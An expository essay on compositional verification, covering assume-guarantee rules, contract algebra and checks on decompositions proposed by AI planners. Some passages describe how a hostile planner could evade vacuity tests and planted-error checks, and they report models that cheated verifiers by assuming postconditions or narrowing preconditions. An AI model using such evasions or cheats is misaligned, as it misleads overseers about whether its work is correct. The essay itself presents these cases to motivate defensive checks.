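For a plan with $n$ parts, let $P_i$ be the process that worker $i$ delivers, $G_i$ what it must guarantee and $A_i$ what it may assume. An obvious rule would ask for two things:

$$A_i \land P_i \Rightarrow G_i \;\text{ for each } i, \qquad\quad G_1 \land \dots \land G_n \;\Rightarrow\; A_1 \land \dots \land A_n$$

and conclude that the processes together satisfy all the guarantees. This rule is unsound. A planner could set every $A_i$ equal to $G_i$, which makes both conditions trivially true, and so "prove" that any processes at all meet any guarantees at all.

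Abadi and Lamport's Decomposition Theorem repairs the rule. Write $\mathrm{safe}(G)$ for the strongest safety property that follows from $G$. Three conditions have to hold for every part:

1. $\mathrm{safe}(G_1) \land \dots \land \mathrm{safe}(G_n) \Rightarrow A_i$.
2. $A_i \land P_i \Rightarrow G_i$.
3. If $A_i$ ever fails, $P_i$ still maintains $\mathrm{safe}(G_i)$ for at least one more step.

Setting $A_i$ equal to $G_i$ no longer helps, because condition 3 then requires a nontrivial fact about the process. Condition 1 involves only contracts, so the planner can prove it before any work begins. Conditions 2 and 3 concern one worker's process at a time. Guarantees may include liveness properties, but in practice the assumptions have to be safety properties, because they must follow from the safety parts of the guarantees.

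For safety properties, the proof can come down to checking single steps. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, describe each part as a machine with a state $s$, an input $i$, a next state $u(s, i)$ and an output $v(s)$. The prover chooses a set of safe states $\varphi$, an assumption $\alpha$ about inputs and a guarantee $\gamma$ about outputs, and shows that

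$$\varphi(s) \land \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad\quad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s))$$

The first formula means that an acceptable input never takes the machine from a safe state to an unsafe one. The second means that safe states produce acceptable outputs. For the process that controls $c$, the safe state is $c = 0$ and the assumption is $d = 0$. Copying 0 into $c$ leaves it at 0, so both formulas hold.

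A further check covers the connections between the machines. The machines' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about its surroundings, must imply each machine's assumption. The machines' guarantees must also imply the whole system's guarantee. The connections can form loops because a machine's output depends on its current state and not directly on its current input, which provides the one-step delay.

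Chip designers use the circular rule. *Next-Generation Formal Property Verification*, by Seligman, Baddam and colleagues, describes a commercial Cadence tool that checks how the pieces of a proof fit together. One of its operations lets a group of assertions serve as assumptions for one another. The tool first proves them all for the first clock cycle, then proves that if all hold up to cycle $N$, each holds at cycle $N+1$.

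Before such tools, engineers combined partial proofs with their own scripts, and Seligman and colleagues list typical mistakes. A script could keep reporting success after someone added a property that no subtask covered. Or engineers might prove a helper assertion for only the first 50 cycles, use it as an assumption elsewhere, and report the final result as proved for all cycles. In both cases, every individual proof was valid, and the mistake was in how the proofs were combined. At Qualcomm, a proof with more than 50 subproofs had taken several days per run. With the tool, it took less than a day because the subproofs ran in parallel and the tool used the circular rule. The proof found seven bugs, one of them two years old. Most of the authors work for Cadence, which sells the tool.

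### Contracts as pairs of sets

An algebra of contracts can be used to calculate whether a set of contracts is sufficient. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) uses a version from earlier work by Benveniste and colleagues. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of all possible behaviours of the whole system. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$ of subsets of $\mathcal{B}$, where $A$ contains the behaviours that satisfy the assumption and $G$ contains those that satisfy the guarantee. A part meets the contract if all of its behaviours in $A$ are also in $G$.

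When the assumption fails, the contract requires nothing, so adding all behaviours outside $A$ to $G$ does not change what the contract requires. This gives the saturated form $(A,\; G \cup (\mathcal{B} \setminus A))$. The two formulas below are for saturated contracts.

A contract $(A', G')$ refines $(A, G)$ if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

$$(A, G) \sqsubseteq (A', G') \quad\text{when}\quad A' \supseteq A \;\text{ and }\; G' \subseteq G$$

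The composition of contracts $(A_1, G_1), \dots, (A_n, G_n)$ is the contract $(A, G)$ with

$$G = G_1 \cap \dots \cap G_n, \qquad\quad A = (A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n) \cup (\mathcal{B} \setminus G)$$

A behaviour belongs to $A$ if every part's assumption holds or some part has broken its contract. So the whole system needs to assume only that all the parts' assumptions hold as long as all parts keep their contracts. If the parts ensure this among themselves, $A$ is all of $\mathcal{B}$ and the system needs no assumption about the outside world.

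In the example of the two processes with $c$ and $d$, all behaviours fall into four kinds, according to which variables ever leave 0. The contract for $c$ assumes that $d$ always stays at 0 and guarantees that $c$ does. The contract for $d$ assumes that $c$ always stays at 0 and guarantees that $d$ does. The specification requires both to stay at 0.

| Behaviour | Allowed by the contract for $c$ | Allowed by the contract for $d$ | Allowed by the specification |
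|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Only $c$ leaves 0 | no | yes | no |
| Only $d$ leaves 0 | yes | no | no |
| Both leave 0 | yes | yes | no |

The composed guarantee $G$ contains the first and last rows, which are the behaviours that both contracts allow. The composed assumption $A$ contains the first row, the only one where both assumptions hold, and the two middle rows, which are outside $G$. The specification corresponds to the contract $(\mathcal{B}, \{\text{both stay at 0}\})$. The composition doesn't refine it, because $G$ contains the last row and $A$ doesn't.

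One way to repair the plan is to remove the assumption from the contract for $d$, so that $d$ has to stay at 0 whatever $c$ does. That contract forbids the last two rows, so $G$ shrinks to the first row, $A$ grows to all of $\mathcal{B}$, and the composition refines the specification. But a process that merely copies $c$ no longer meets the contract for $d$. The other way is to put the one-step delay back. The sets in the table record only whether a variable ever left 0, not which left first. If each contract requires its variable to stay at 0 for one moment longer than the other has, the last row disappears, because the variable that left first broke its contract, or both did if they left together.

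For specifications that consist of one requirement per part, Kanno and colleagues prove exactly when a split is correct without such delays. Each part's guarantee must imply whatever its neighbours assume about it, and the assumptions must not form a loop. Earlier work had shown that these conditions are sufficient, and Kanno and colleagues show that they are also necessary. The original plan for $c$ and $d$ fails because its assumptions form a loop.

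Regrouping subtasks can create a loop of assumptions where there was none. Suppose there are four workers. Worker 1 assumes something about worker 4, worker 3 assumes something about worker 2, and there are no other assumptions. If workers 1 and 2 then form one team with a joint contract, and workers 3 and 4 form another, each team assumes something about the other. Worker 2's promise, which was unconditional, now depends on worker 4's behaviour. A planner that gives two subtasks to the same worker under a joint contract therefore has to prove the composition again. Kanno and colleagues show that any grouping is safe if only one worker makes assumptions, or if all assumptions concern the same worker.

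### Can every correct plan be proved this way?

A rule is complete if it can prove every true statement of the kind it covers. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that the non-circular rule is complete by taking $h$ to be a full description of everything the first process does. Such a proof always exists, but it saves no work.

Some circular rules are incomplete. Namjoshi and Trefler show this for a rule by Kenneth McMillan, using an example in which two jugglers pass four tokens around a circle. Each left hand takes a token from the other juggler's right hand, and each right hand takes one from the same juggler's left. All hands start full, so both left hands are always full. The rule cannot prove this because the proof may use only the properties in the goal, which concern left hands. But whether a left hand is full at the next step depends on the other juggler's right hand. The proof succeeds once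 each juggler also guarantees a full right hand. Subtask contracts may likewise have to guarantee more than the specification requires.

Namjoshi and Trefler also show that Abadi and Lamport's rule is incomplete. In their example, one process copies $y$ into $x$ while the other keeps making $y$ true, so $x$ becomes true again and again. The first process needs a liveness assumption about $y$, but the rule only supports assumptions that follow from safety properties. Abadi and Lamport had stated that their theorem is complete. Both claims may hold if the completeness result allows a proof to treat the whole system as a single part, since the counterexample keeps the two processes separate. Abadi and Lamport attach no significance to completeness, because decomposition simplifies a proof only if the parts work under simple assumptions.

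Namjoshi and Trefler construct a circular rule that is both sound and complete. Its helper properties need to mention only the variables that the processes share, provided that any assumptions about the surroundings also mention only those variables. They also show how to turn circular proofs under this rule into non-circular ones, and vice versa. Circular reasoning therefore doesn't make more plans provable, though it can make proofs easier to find and read.

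### How much the choice of split matters

Much of the evidence on the effort these proofs require comes from model checking, in which a program searches all the states a system can reach. If each of $n$ parts has up to $K$ states, the whole may have up to $K^n$, so checking the parts separately ought to save a lot of work.

In practice, assume-guarantee reasoning often can't handle larger systems than checking the whole at once. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tried every way of dividing each system in a set into two parts. They generated the assumptions with an algorithm, used two different verifiers, and made the systems larger by adding more copies of repeated tasks. Assume-guarantee reasoning handled larger systems in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger, results the researchers called discouraging.

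Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), who chose their abstractions (simplified descriptions of the parts) themselves, also report in *You assume, we guarantee* that success depended critically on constructing suitable ones. Lamport grew sceptical enough of compositional proofs to subtitle his paper *Composition* "A Way to Make Proofs Harder".

Later work got better results by splitting the system more carefully. In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) break a system into many small components and then rejoin some of them. Their tool starts with the component that the required property mentions and adds the others one at a time, simplifying each first. It stops as soon as no error is reachable, so it may never analyze the remaining components.

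One of their examples is a protocol in which a manager and several databases must agree on whether to commit a transaction. With ten databases, the standard model checker TLC had not finished after an hour. Checking the system as four components took 1 minute 32 seconds, and joining two of the four reduced this to 51 seconds.

On 33 benchmark problems, the tool ran four strategies in parallel, including checking the whole system with TLC. It solved 32 problems within ten minutes, compared with 24 for TLC alone with the same number of threads. It solved all eight extra problems by splitting the system. One of them, a lock server, took three seconds and 61 states. But checking the whole system was the fastest strategy in 18 of the 32 solved problems, and no single way of splitting was best for the rest. Splitting helped mainly when a system broke into at least four components, which may partly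 explain the poor results for two-way splits in 2008. The two studies used different systems and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The split can also determine whether the workers succeed at all. Kanno and colleagues simulated 12 controllers in a ring. Each runs a pump that fills its own tank and a neighbour's, and each must keep its water levels within limits for 300 seconds. Controllers in the same group plan together. They treat pumps outside the group as an unpredictable disturbance and know only its limits. The margin in the table measures how comfortably the worst-off group meets its requirements, and a negative margin means a group cannot guarantee them.

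| Grouping | Longest computation for a group | Smallest margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 groups of one | 0.34 s | −2.18 | most groups fail |
| 3 groups of four | 5.28 s | −1.76 | one group fails |
| 2 groups of six | 27.28 s | +1.24 | all succeed |
| 1 group of twelve | 161.89 s | +2.83 | succeeds |
| Tailored groups of four, two, three and three | 5.44 s | +0.82 | all succeed |

The tailored grouping places the boundaries so that only controllers with looser requirements are exposed to pumps outside their group. Planning with it was about 30 times faster than planning for all twelve together, but left a smaller margin. All five groupings are logically correct decompositions, so a proof checker would accept each one, including the one in which most groups fail.

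## Can a decomposition pass the check and still be worthless?

When Kanno and colleagues put each of the twelve pump controllers in its own group, most of them failed, although the split was logically correct. A composition proof doesn't show that anyone can meet the contracts, that the subtasks are any easier than the original task, or, most dangerously, that the plan's assumptions about the outside world are true.

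### Contracts that contradict one another

Anything follows from a contradiction. The contract $d : [true, false]$ was easy to spot because it demanded the impossible all by itself, but a contradiction can also be spread over several contracts. Suppose the planner asks the first sorter to return more records than the second, and the second to return more records than the first. Neither demand looks alarming. Together they entail every statement `S` whatsoever:

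```lean
theorem anything (c d : List Record) (S : Prop)
    (h1 : d.length < c.length)
    (h2 : c.length < d.length) : S :=
  absurd h1 (Nat.lt_asymm h2)
```

If `S` is the sorting specification, the composition proof succeeds even when the merge contract asks for nothing.

Such contradictions also arise by accident. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes AI agents that translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry lists the zeros of a Fresnel integral in one quadrant of the complex plane by increasing absolute value. The agents' version listed them by increasing real part. Some of these zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first. No such list exists, which made the theorem's assumptions contradictory. Its proof compiled, and every language model that judged the translation accepted it.

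A mechanical test caught the error. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a placeholder that nothing is known about, then compiles the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the assumptions. The test is one of a set of vacuity checks that also flag suspiciously trivial proofs. On 617 statements from research-level Lean projects, these checks raised 12 alarms, 4 of them for real defects.

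A hostile planner could evade the placeholder test by writing a proof that first splits the specification into two clauses and then derives each from the contradiction. That proof will not compile for a placeholder that has no clauses, so the test will not flag it.

A safer check requires a witness, a set of results that satisfies all the contracts at once. For the sorting plan, the planner could provide the halves, sorted halves and merged list for the keys 3, 1, 2, and a program could quickly check them against the contracts. If the contracts contradict one another, no witness exists.

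### Consistent contracts that nobody can meet

In the streaming version of the sort, a planner might require each sorter to send the smallest record in its half before reading the second record. Every half has a smallest record, so a right answer always exists and the contract passes Morgan's feasibility test, but the sorter, having read at most one record, can only guess which is smallest.

For a contract $C$, an input $i$ and an output $o$, the difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

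$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{consistent:}\quad & \exists i\; \exists o\;\; C(i, o)\\
\text{feasible:}\quad & \forall i\; \exists o\;\; C(i, o)\\
\text{realisable:}\quad & \exists f\; \forall i\;\; C(i, f(i))
\end{aligned}
$$

In the last line, $f$ is the worker's program, which must compute each output from what the worker has seen so far. A witness for one input shows only that a contract is consistent. To show that a contract is realisable, the planner has to supply a program and a proof that it works for every input. The program can be very slow.

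Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, prove that there are exactly five reasons why an agent may be unable to realise a goal:

- The agent can't observe something that the goal depends on.
- It can't control something that the goal constrains.
- The goal depends on future events.
- Outside events can make the goal impossible.
- The goal has no deadline, so the agent can postpone it forever.

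In one of Letier and van Lamsweerde's examples, a controller has to keep a mine from flooding. It can't realise the goal "the pump motor runs when the water is high", because it reads only a sensor's signal and sets only a switch. Their definition is stricter than the one above, because it rules out restricting the controller more than the goal requires. For example, a controller that can't measure the water level could satisfy "the switch is on when the water is high" by always keeping the switch on, but this wouldn't count as realising the goal.

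Realisability becomes much harder to decide when several workers each see only part of what is going on. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, consider a temporal-logic specification and a fixed arrangement of communicating processors. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether the processors can be programmed to jointly satisfy the specification whatever the environment does.

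Finkbeiner and Schewe's *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* shows that the problem is undecidable exactly when two workers each receive information from the environment that the other can't fully deduce. Two sorters that each see only their own half are such a pair. Sorting itself is easy to realise, but no single algorithm can handle every specification for workers arranged this way.

A planner can still get a verdict on a particular split. In *Semi-Automatic Distributed Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Schewe give a rule for proving that workers can jointly satisfy a specification $\psi$. Somebody supplies a contract $\varphi_i$ for each worker, and two things must hold:

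1. $\varphi_1 \land \dots \land \varphi_n \Rightarrow \psi$.
2. Each worker $i$ has a program that guarantees $\varphi_i$ whatever the other workers do.

An algorithm can check both conditions for finite-state programs. The rule is also complete, because a full description of each worker's program can serve as its contract.

In the example, two processes share a resource, and an arbiter passes permission back and forth between them. The specification forbids using the resource at the same time. Neither process can guarantee this alone, because the other might use the resource constantly. The contracts therefore require each process to use the resource only with permission and to be able to release it again and again. Each process must also ensure the whole specification as long as the other does the same. Either process can meet its contract by using the resource when permission arrives and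 releasing it one step later.

Finding the split is the undecidable part, which is the planner's job. Checking the split can still take time doubly exponential in the length of a contract, or worse, which is a good reason to keep contracts short. A planner can prove that a plan exists by presenting one, but if it reports that no plan exists, people have no general method of confirming this.

### Splits that leave the whole difficulty in one subtask

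A planner could propose copying the list and then having another worker sort the copy. The composition proof is trivial, and the ban on "sort by sorting" doesn't apply because the plan never calls itself. It only passes on the original task under a new name.

Any specification $S$ has a worthless decomposition that passes the check. For any statement $X$, the subtasks "establish $X$" and "establish that $X$ implies $S$" together entail $S$. If $X$ is trivial, all the difficulty is in the second subtask, which doesn't look like the original task and so escapes a check for copies of it. Every contract may be realisable and the final result would be correct, but the decomposition brings the customer no closer to having it. No test of logical validity can detect this, because the problem is how hard the subtasks are, which has to be measured separately.

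### Assumptions that the planner adds

The planner may also assume something about the input or the outside world. This plan returns the list exactly as it came:

```lean
theorem lazy_plan (l : List Record) (h : Ordered l) :
    Spec l l := ⟨h, List.Perm.refl l⟩
```

The proof is valid because the theorem's hypothesis `h` is that the list is already in order. `#print axioms` won't list `h`, since `h` isn't an axiom.

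Added assumptions need not be this crude, and an honest planner may have a good reason to make one. Letier and van Lamsweerde discuss an autopilot that must enable reverse thrust when a plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot can't observe this directly, so the goal isn't realisable. One of their methods for repairing such goals adds the assumption that the plane is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning, which lets the autopilot rely on a wheel sensor. But nobody is responsible for making this assumption true, and, as Letier and van Lamsweerde point out, it is false when a plane aquaplanes on a wet runway.

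This is why a false assumption is more dangerous than an impossible demand. A worker has to deliver whatever its contract demands and prove it. If the demand is impossible, the worker can't produce the proof, and the project loses time and money. But no worker has to make an assumption true, so if it is false, every worker can meet its contract and every proof can pass, and the result can still be wrong.

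| Defect in the plan | What happens when work begins | Can a wrong result get through? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts contradict one another | Some worker can't prove that it met its contract | No |
| A contract is consistent but not realisable | That worker can't prove that it met its contract | No |
| One subtask contains the whole difficulty | That worker has as much to do as before | No |
| The planner added a false assumption | Every worker may succeed | Yes |

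The first three answers hold only if people require proofs from the workers. If they accept a worker's unproven claim that it met its contract, contradictory contracts are as dangerous as false assumptions.

### Three conditions for a good split

Requirements engineers, who work out what a planned system must do, faced these problems long before AI planners existed. Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, proposed a catalogue of common ways to split a goal, each proved correct once so that engineers can reuse it. Van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, gives three conditions for a correct split. With $D$ for the known facts about the surroundings, they are:

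$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{complete:}\quad & C_1, \dots, C_n, D \models S\\
\text{consistent:}\quad & C_1, \dots, C_n, D \not\models false\\
\text{minimal:}\quad & \text{without any one of the } C_i, \text{ the rest and } D \text{ no longer entail } S
\end{aligned}
$$

A composition proof establishes completeness. In one of van Lamsweerde's examples, a train has to reach the next block of track. The proposed subgoals are that the signal eventually changes to "go" and that a train on the current block with a "go" signal eventually moves on. A solver found a counterexample in which the train goes back to the previous block before the signal changes. The missing subgoal is that the train waits where it is until it can move forward.

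The other two conditions still allow some worthless plans. Consistency excludes contradictory contracts. Minimality excludes subtasks that the specification doesn't need, but the plan to copy the list and sort the copy passes, because neither subtask is sufficient alone. The lazy plan passes all three conditions. Its one subtask, "return the list unchanged", is necessary, and there is no contradiction because ordered lists exist. The false assumption is in $D$, which the conditions take as given. None of the three conditions requires realisability, which van Lamsweerde makes a separate requirement on whoever is to carry out a goal.

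### Planting errors that the check must find

A check that never fails may be broken. *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a system, designed with this possibility in mind, that lets a language model split up proofs about computer chips. The proofs concern information flow, for example whether a secret key can affect how long a chip takes to respond. The standard method runs two copies of the circuit with the same public inputs but different secrets, and proves that an observer sees the same thing from both. A solver often gets stuck on such proofs because it has to reason about two complex circuits at once.

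Claude Opus 4.7 proposes how to make the proof easier. It can replace a complicated module $M$ with a summary $M^{\#}$ that obeys a simple law $C$ and is otherwise free to do anything. The solver then has to prove two things, where $D$ is the whole design and $P$ the security property:

$$M \models C, \qquad\quad D[M^{\#}] \models P$$

The real module refines the summary, so a proof about the design with the summary also holds for the real design. Alternatively, the model can propose relations between the two copies, for instance that their counters always agree. The solver must prove these relations along with $P$.

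Two planted errors test the setup. For the first, the system replaces $C$ with a law that the module violates, and the solver must find a counterexample. If it doesn't, the setup for the first proof would accept anything, perhaps because its assumptions are contradictory. The second is a circuit with a deliberate leak, which the solver must find. If it misses the leak, something is wrong with the property, the assumptions or the summary. A control program also rejects new assumptions, changes to the original property, and proposed relations that only restate the property.

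Dai and colleagues tested the system on nine problems built from real circuit designs. Times are for the solver alone:

| Problem | What the model supplied | Original proof | Proof after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked multiplier | summary | 39.3 s | 0.84 s |
| Floating-point divider | summary | 281.4 s | 7.1 s |
| Masked adder | summary | 1,224 s | 2.0 s |
| Step of the Keccak hash function | summary | 1,459 s | 59.0 s |
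| PicoRV32 processor | relations | 212 s | 57.7 s |
| Ibex processor | relations | unfinished after 12 h | 55.8 s |
| HMAC circuit, first property | relations | 502 s | 21.7 s |
| HMAC circuit, second property | relations | 8,020 s | 26.0 s |
| Small cipher | both | unfinished after 12 h | 13.8 s |

The solver found every planted error. Each attempt by the model took about 25 seconds on average, and the system usually needed one to four attempts. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right kind of split for all nine problems on its first attempt, but in three cases it chose the wrong part of the circuit. The solver accepted six of the nine splits at first, and all nine after the model received the reasons for the failures.

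The small cipher also shows that a sound split can leave the problem as hard as before. With only the summary, or only the relations, the solver was still running after 12 hours.

Planted errors reveal a setup that accepts everything, but not one that excludes only the difficult cases. Suppose the sorting plan assumes that the list arrives in order, and someone plants the false law "the output is always empty". Any ordered list with a record in it is a counterexample, so the setup passes the test and the bad assumption goes undetected. In Dai and colleagues' system, the language model itself writes the false law and the leaky circuit. That is reasonable if the model's mistakes are unintentional, but a hostile planner could choose errors that its faulty setup would detect, so people or an independent program should choose them instead.

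### Altering programs to expose weak contracts

Planted errors can also measure how much a contract demands. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, use a language model to write contracts for the functions of existing C programs. A contract such as "the result is a number" is correct for countless programs and helps to prove almost nothing. SpecSyn therefore makes many altered versions of each function, for instance by changing an operator or deleting a statement, and calculates

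$$r = \frac{\text{altered versions that violate the contract}}{\text{all altered versions}}$$

It discards alterations that clearly make no difference, such as those that compile to an identical binary. If $r$ is below 0.75, the model receives an altered version that passed and must add a clause that excludes it. In the sorting plan, a merge program altered to drop its last record would satisfy "the output is in order" but violate the permutation clause.

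On 50 C files, the generated contracts covered 75.9% of the clauses in reference contracts, mostly written by experts. Without the refinement stage, they covered 63.3%. Each round of refinement also gives the model another chance to correct clauses that the verifier rejected, so the alterations may not account for the whole gain. In a separate test on 1,421 properties, the verifier proved 1,022 using SpecSyn's contracts and 883 using those from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The method takes nearly two hours per file and needs a working program to alter. For a subtask that nobody has done yet, that could be a simple, slow program, such as insertion sort for a sorting subtask.

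An altered program that passes can also reveal an added assumption. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) examines five faulty programs that an AI-based verifier wrongly passed. In three cases, the AI had narrowed the permitted inputs. One of these programs, which reads groups of parentheses separated by spaces, failed on empty strings and on strings with extra spaces. The AI's precondition excluded exactly those inputs. The other two failed only on decimal fractions, and the AI had declared that all inputs were whole numbers. In another case, the AI had to define "maximum" and copied the faulty program's calculation into the definition.

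### Forbidding new assumptions

The best protection against added assumptions is to fix the final theorem in advance. Each contract in the composition proof is a hypothesis that disappears once a worker has proved it. After the last subtask, the remaining theorem must be exactly the one people wrote: for every list `l`, the plan's output satisfies `Spec`. No worker had to prove the assumption `h` in the lazy plan, so `h` would still be in the theorem, and a tool such as Comparator would reject it. For a plane on a runway, some assumptions have to remain, and people must approve each one.

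Like `admit()`, the `assume` statement in Verus lets a proof use a fact without proving it. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a language model had to prove a function's postcondition and instead wrote it inside an `assume` statement. Comparing the program's assumptions before and after the model's work catches this. *TLA-Verus* (2026) uses one check for changes to the task and another for faked proofs, because a proof can assume `false` even when the task is unchanged, and the assumption can be inside a macro. The benchmark *VeriContest* (2026) runs Verus with the `--no-cheating` option and requires a model's preconditions to be neither stronger nor weaker than the true ones.

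*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds checks for cheating into a model's training. A partial proof without cheating scores between 0 and 1, and a complete one between 2 and 3. A program that passes the verifier with an altered specification scores between −1 and 0. One that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing. After this training, a model with 35 billion parameters wrote verified programs for 93.5% of test problems in the language Dafny, up from 66.1% before. A program counted only if it passed both the verifier and the checks for cheating.

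## How well do AI systems propose decompositions that pass?

If checks rule out cheating, a planner can pass only by finding contracts that together entail the specification and that workers can meet. Language models have often failed at this, even when they could write a good contract for a single function.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, test models on DafnyCOMP, which contains 400 automatically generated programs in the language Dafny. Each program has two to five functions, with no circular calls. The functions form a chain in 300 programs, and the calls branch in the other 100. The code is already written, and the model has to write the contracts. Dafny verifies each function separately, using only the contracts of the functions it calls, so the contracts have to fit together.

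On earlier benchmarks with one function per program, leading models wrote well-formed Dafny more than 99% of the time and code that passed verification more than 58% of the time. On DafnyCOMP's chains, the best model verified 2% of the programs with eight attempts at each, and most models verified less than 1%. The difficulty persisted for branching programs and with larger computing budgets. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026, and newer models may do much better.

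Independent errors alone would not produce scores this low. A model that got each function right with probability 0.58 would verify 34% of two-function programs and 7% of five-function programs at the first attempt. The functions in DafnyCOMP may simply be harder, but tests on single functions also miss contracts that are too weak for other functions to rely on. For example, a sorting function is easier to verify if its contract requires only that the output be in order, and not that it also be a permutation of the input. The omission does no harm until another function needs the permutation clause. Xu and colleagues list fragile specifications, mismatches between code and proof, and unstable reasoning among the recurring causes of failure.

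### Revising contracts that don't fit

If the first contracts rarely fit, a system needs a way to change them. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every function in a C program its own AI agent, and only that agent may change the function's contract. When one function calls another, the caller's agent reads the called function's code, guesses its contract, and tries to verify its own function on that assumption without waiting for the other agent. If the real contract differs from the guess, the caller's agent checks its proof again.

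The contracts can conflict in three ways, which the sorting plan can illustrate:

- The merge contract promises only an ordered list. The agent for the whole sort also needs the permutation clause, so it asks the merge agent to add it.
- The merge contract assumes two lists of equal length. The halves of a three-record list can't satisfy this, so the agent for the whole sort asks the merge agent to drop the assumption.
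- The merge contract assumes that both lists are in order, and it really needs this. A function that merges lists it received from elsewhere must add the same assumption to its own contract, and whatever calls that function must then make it true.

One repair can break a contract several calls away, so the agents pass requests up and down the program until they have nothing left to fix or run out of attempts. Earlier tools finish the contracts of the called functions first and can't change them later.

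In October 2026, Lin and colleagues compared VERDICT with two such tools, Preguss and SpecSyn, on 15 C programs. (SpecSyn is the system that alters programs to expose weak contracts.) All three tools used the same models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had to rule out runtime errors, such as invalid memory access or division by zero. The table gives the share of possible runtime errors ruled out with Opus 4.5 in four of the programs:

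| Program | Functions | Depth of calls | VERDICT | Preguss | SpecSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clib | 55 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| contiki | 10 | 4 | 100% | 53.8% | 33.9% |
| Part of an X.509 parser | 53 | 10 | 100% | 96.2% | 45.0% |
| The full X.509 parser | 210 | 16 | 100% | 58.3% | 23.5% |

The full parser, which reads security certificates, has 20,423 lines. VERDICT took just under 6 hours on it, SpecSyn 18 hours and Preguss 70. An earlier verification of the parser took experts months. On easy programs, VERDICT's extra coordination doesn't save time. It took eight minutes on clib, while Preguss took three.

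These percentages can't be compared with the 2% on DafnyCOMP, which counts whole programs. By a stricter count, VERDICT proved everything, including every contract clause its agents had written, for seven of the 15 programs with both models. Contracts can also be weaker if they only need to rule out runtime errors rather than prove full correctness. For example, a merge function that always returns an empty list is incorrect but has no runtime errors.

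With Opus 4.5, about 9% of the clauses the agents wrote for the full parser remained unproved. Lin and colleagues guarantee the result for a group of functions only if their agents have proved everything, so the guarantee doesn't yet cover the whole parser. It also depends on the preconditions of any function that nothing else in the group calls being true. In the third kind of conflict, an assumption moves up from contract to contract. If no caller can make it true, it ends up in the contract of the top function, unless people have fixed that contract in advance.

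### Scoring a split before anyone works on it

A planner that tries many splits needs a quick way to tell which ones are worth pursuing. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a score for this. The paper's system proves theorems about programs in Lean by recursively splitting them into lemmas.

Let $G$ be the theorem and $L_1, \dots, L_k$ the proposed lemmas. The first part of the score, $v$, is 1 if Lean accepts a proof of $G$ that uses every lemma and random tests find no counterexample to any lemma. Otherwise it is 0. The first condition requires the composition proof, and the second removes many unprovable lemmas.

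The other part measures how much simpler the lemmas are. Let $d$ be the number of operators in a statement, counting both logical ones such as "and" and program operations such as taking a list's length. The score is

$$
v \cdot \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\bar d}{d(G)},\; 0\right), \qquad \bar d = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}
$$

The quantity $\bar d$ is close to the operator count of the most complicated lemma, but it also falls a little when any other lemma gets simpler. The constant $T$ controls how much the other lemmas affect $\bar d$.

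In one example, a program finds the only element that occurs once in a list where all others occur twice. The theorem stating that the program works has 18 operators. One lemma about the element that occurs once has 7 operators, and another about the remaining elements has 8. With $T = 1$, $\bar d$ is about 8.3 and the score is 0.54.

Every specification $S$ can be split into "establish $X$" and "establish that $X$ implies $S$", which is worthless. This split scores 0 because the second subtask contains all the operators of $S$ and more, so $\bar d$ exceeds $d(S)$. But the number of operators is only a rough measure of difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one line but is hard to prove. The score also counts a function defined elsewhere as one operator, however long its definition, so a hostile planner that could add its own definitions might hide a hard problem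 inside one.

Li and colleagues used the score as the reward when training their eight-billion-parameter model, and also to rank splits when the model searches for a proof. The search repeatedly splits whichever lemma has the most operators. The same model then tries to prove the remaining lemmas, using Lean's error messages to correct its attempts.

The system proved 62.0% of 427 theorems from three benchmarks. The best of the other systems, a prover with 32 billion parameters, reached 23.8%. Leading general models did no better, but they had to write each proof in one pass, without seeing Lean's errors. A more informative comparison varies who makes the split and who proves the lemmas, on the 189 tasks of the benchmark Verina:

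| Who split the theorem | Who proved the lemmas | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Gemini 3 Flash, in one piece | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| The trained model | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | The trained model | 59.2% |
| The trained model | The trained model | 68.7% |

Splitting proofs into lemmas doubled the success rate, although part of the gain may come from repairing each lemma separately. Training the model to prove lemmas helped about as much as training it to split proofs, so bad splits were not the only cause of failure.

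Even after training, many splits failed. Random tests refuted at least one lemma in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark. In the other runs, Lean rejected the composition proof for 45% to 59% of the proposed splits. Some of those lemmas may still have entailed the theorem, since a rejected proof shows only that that proof was wrong. On Verina, the score predicted success well. A theorem that the system proved had a higher score than one it didn't prove about 90% of the time.

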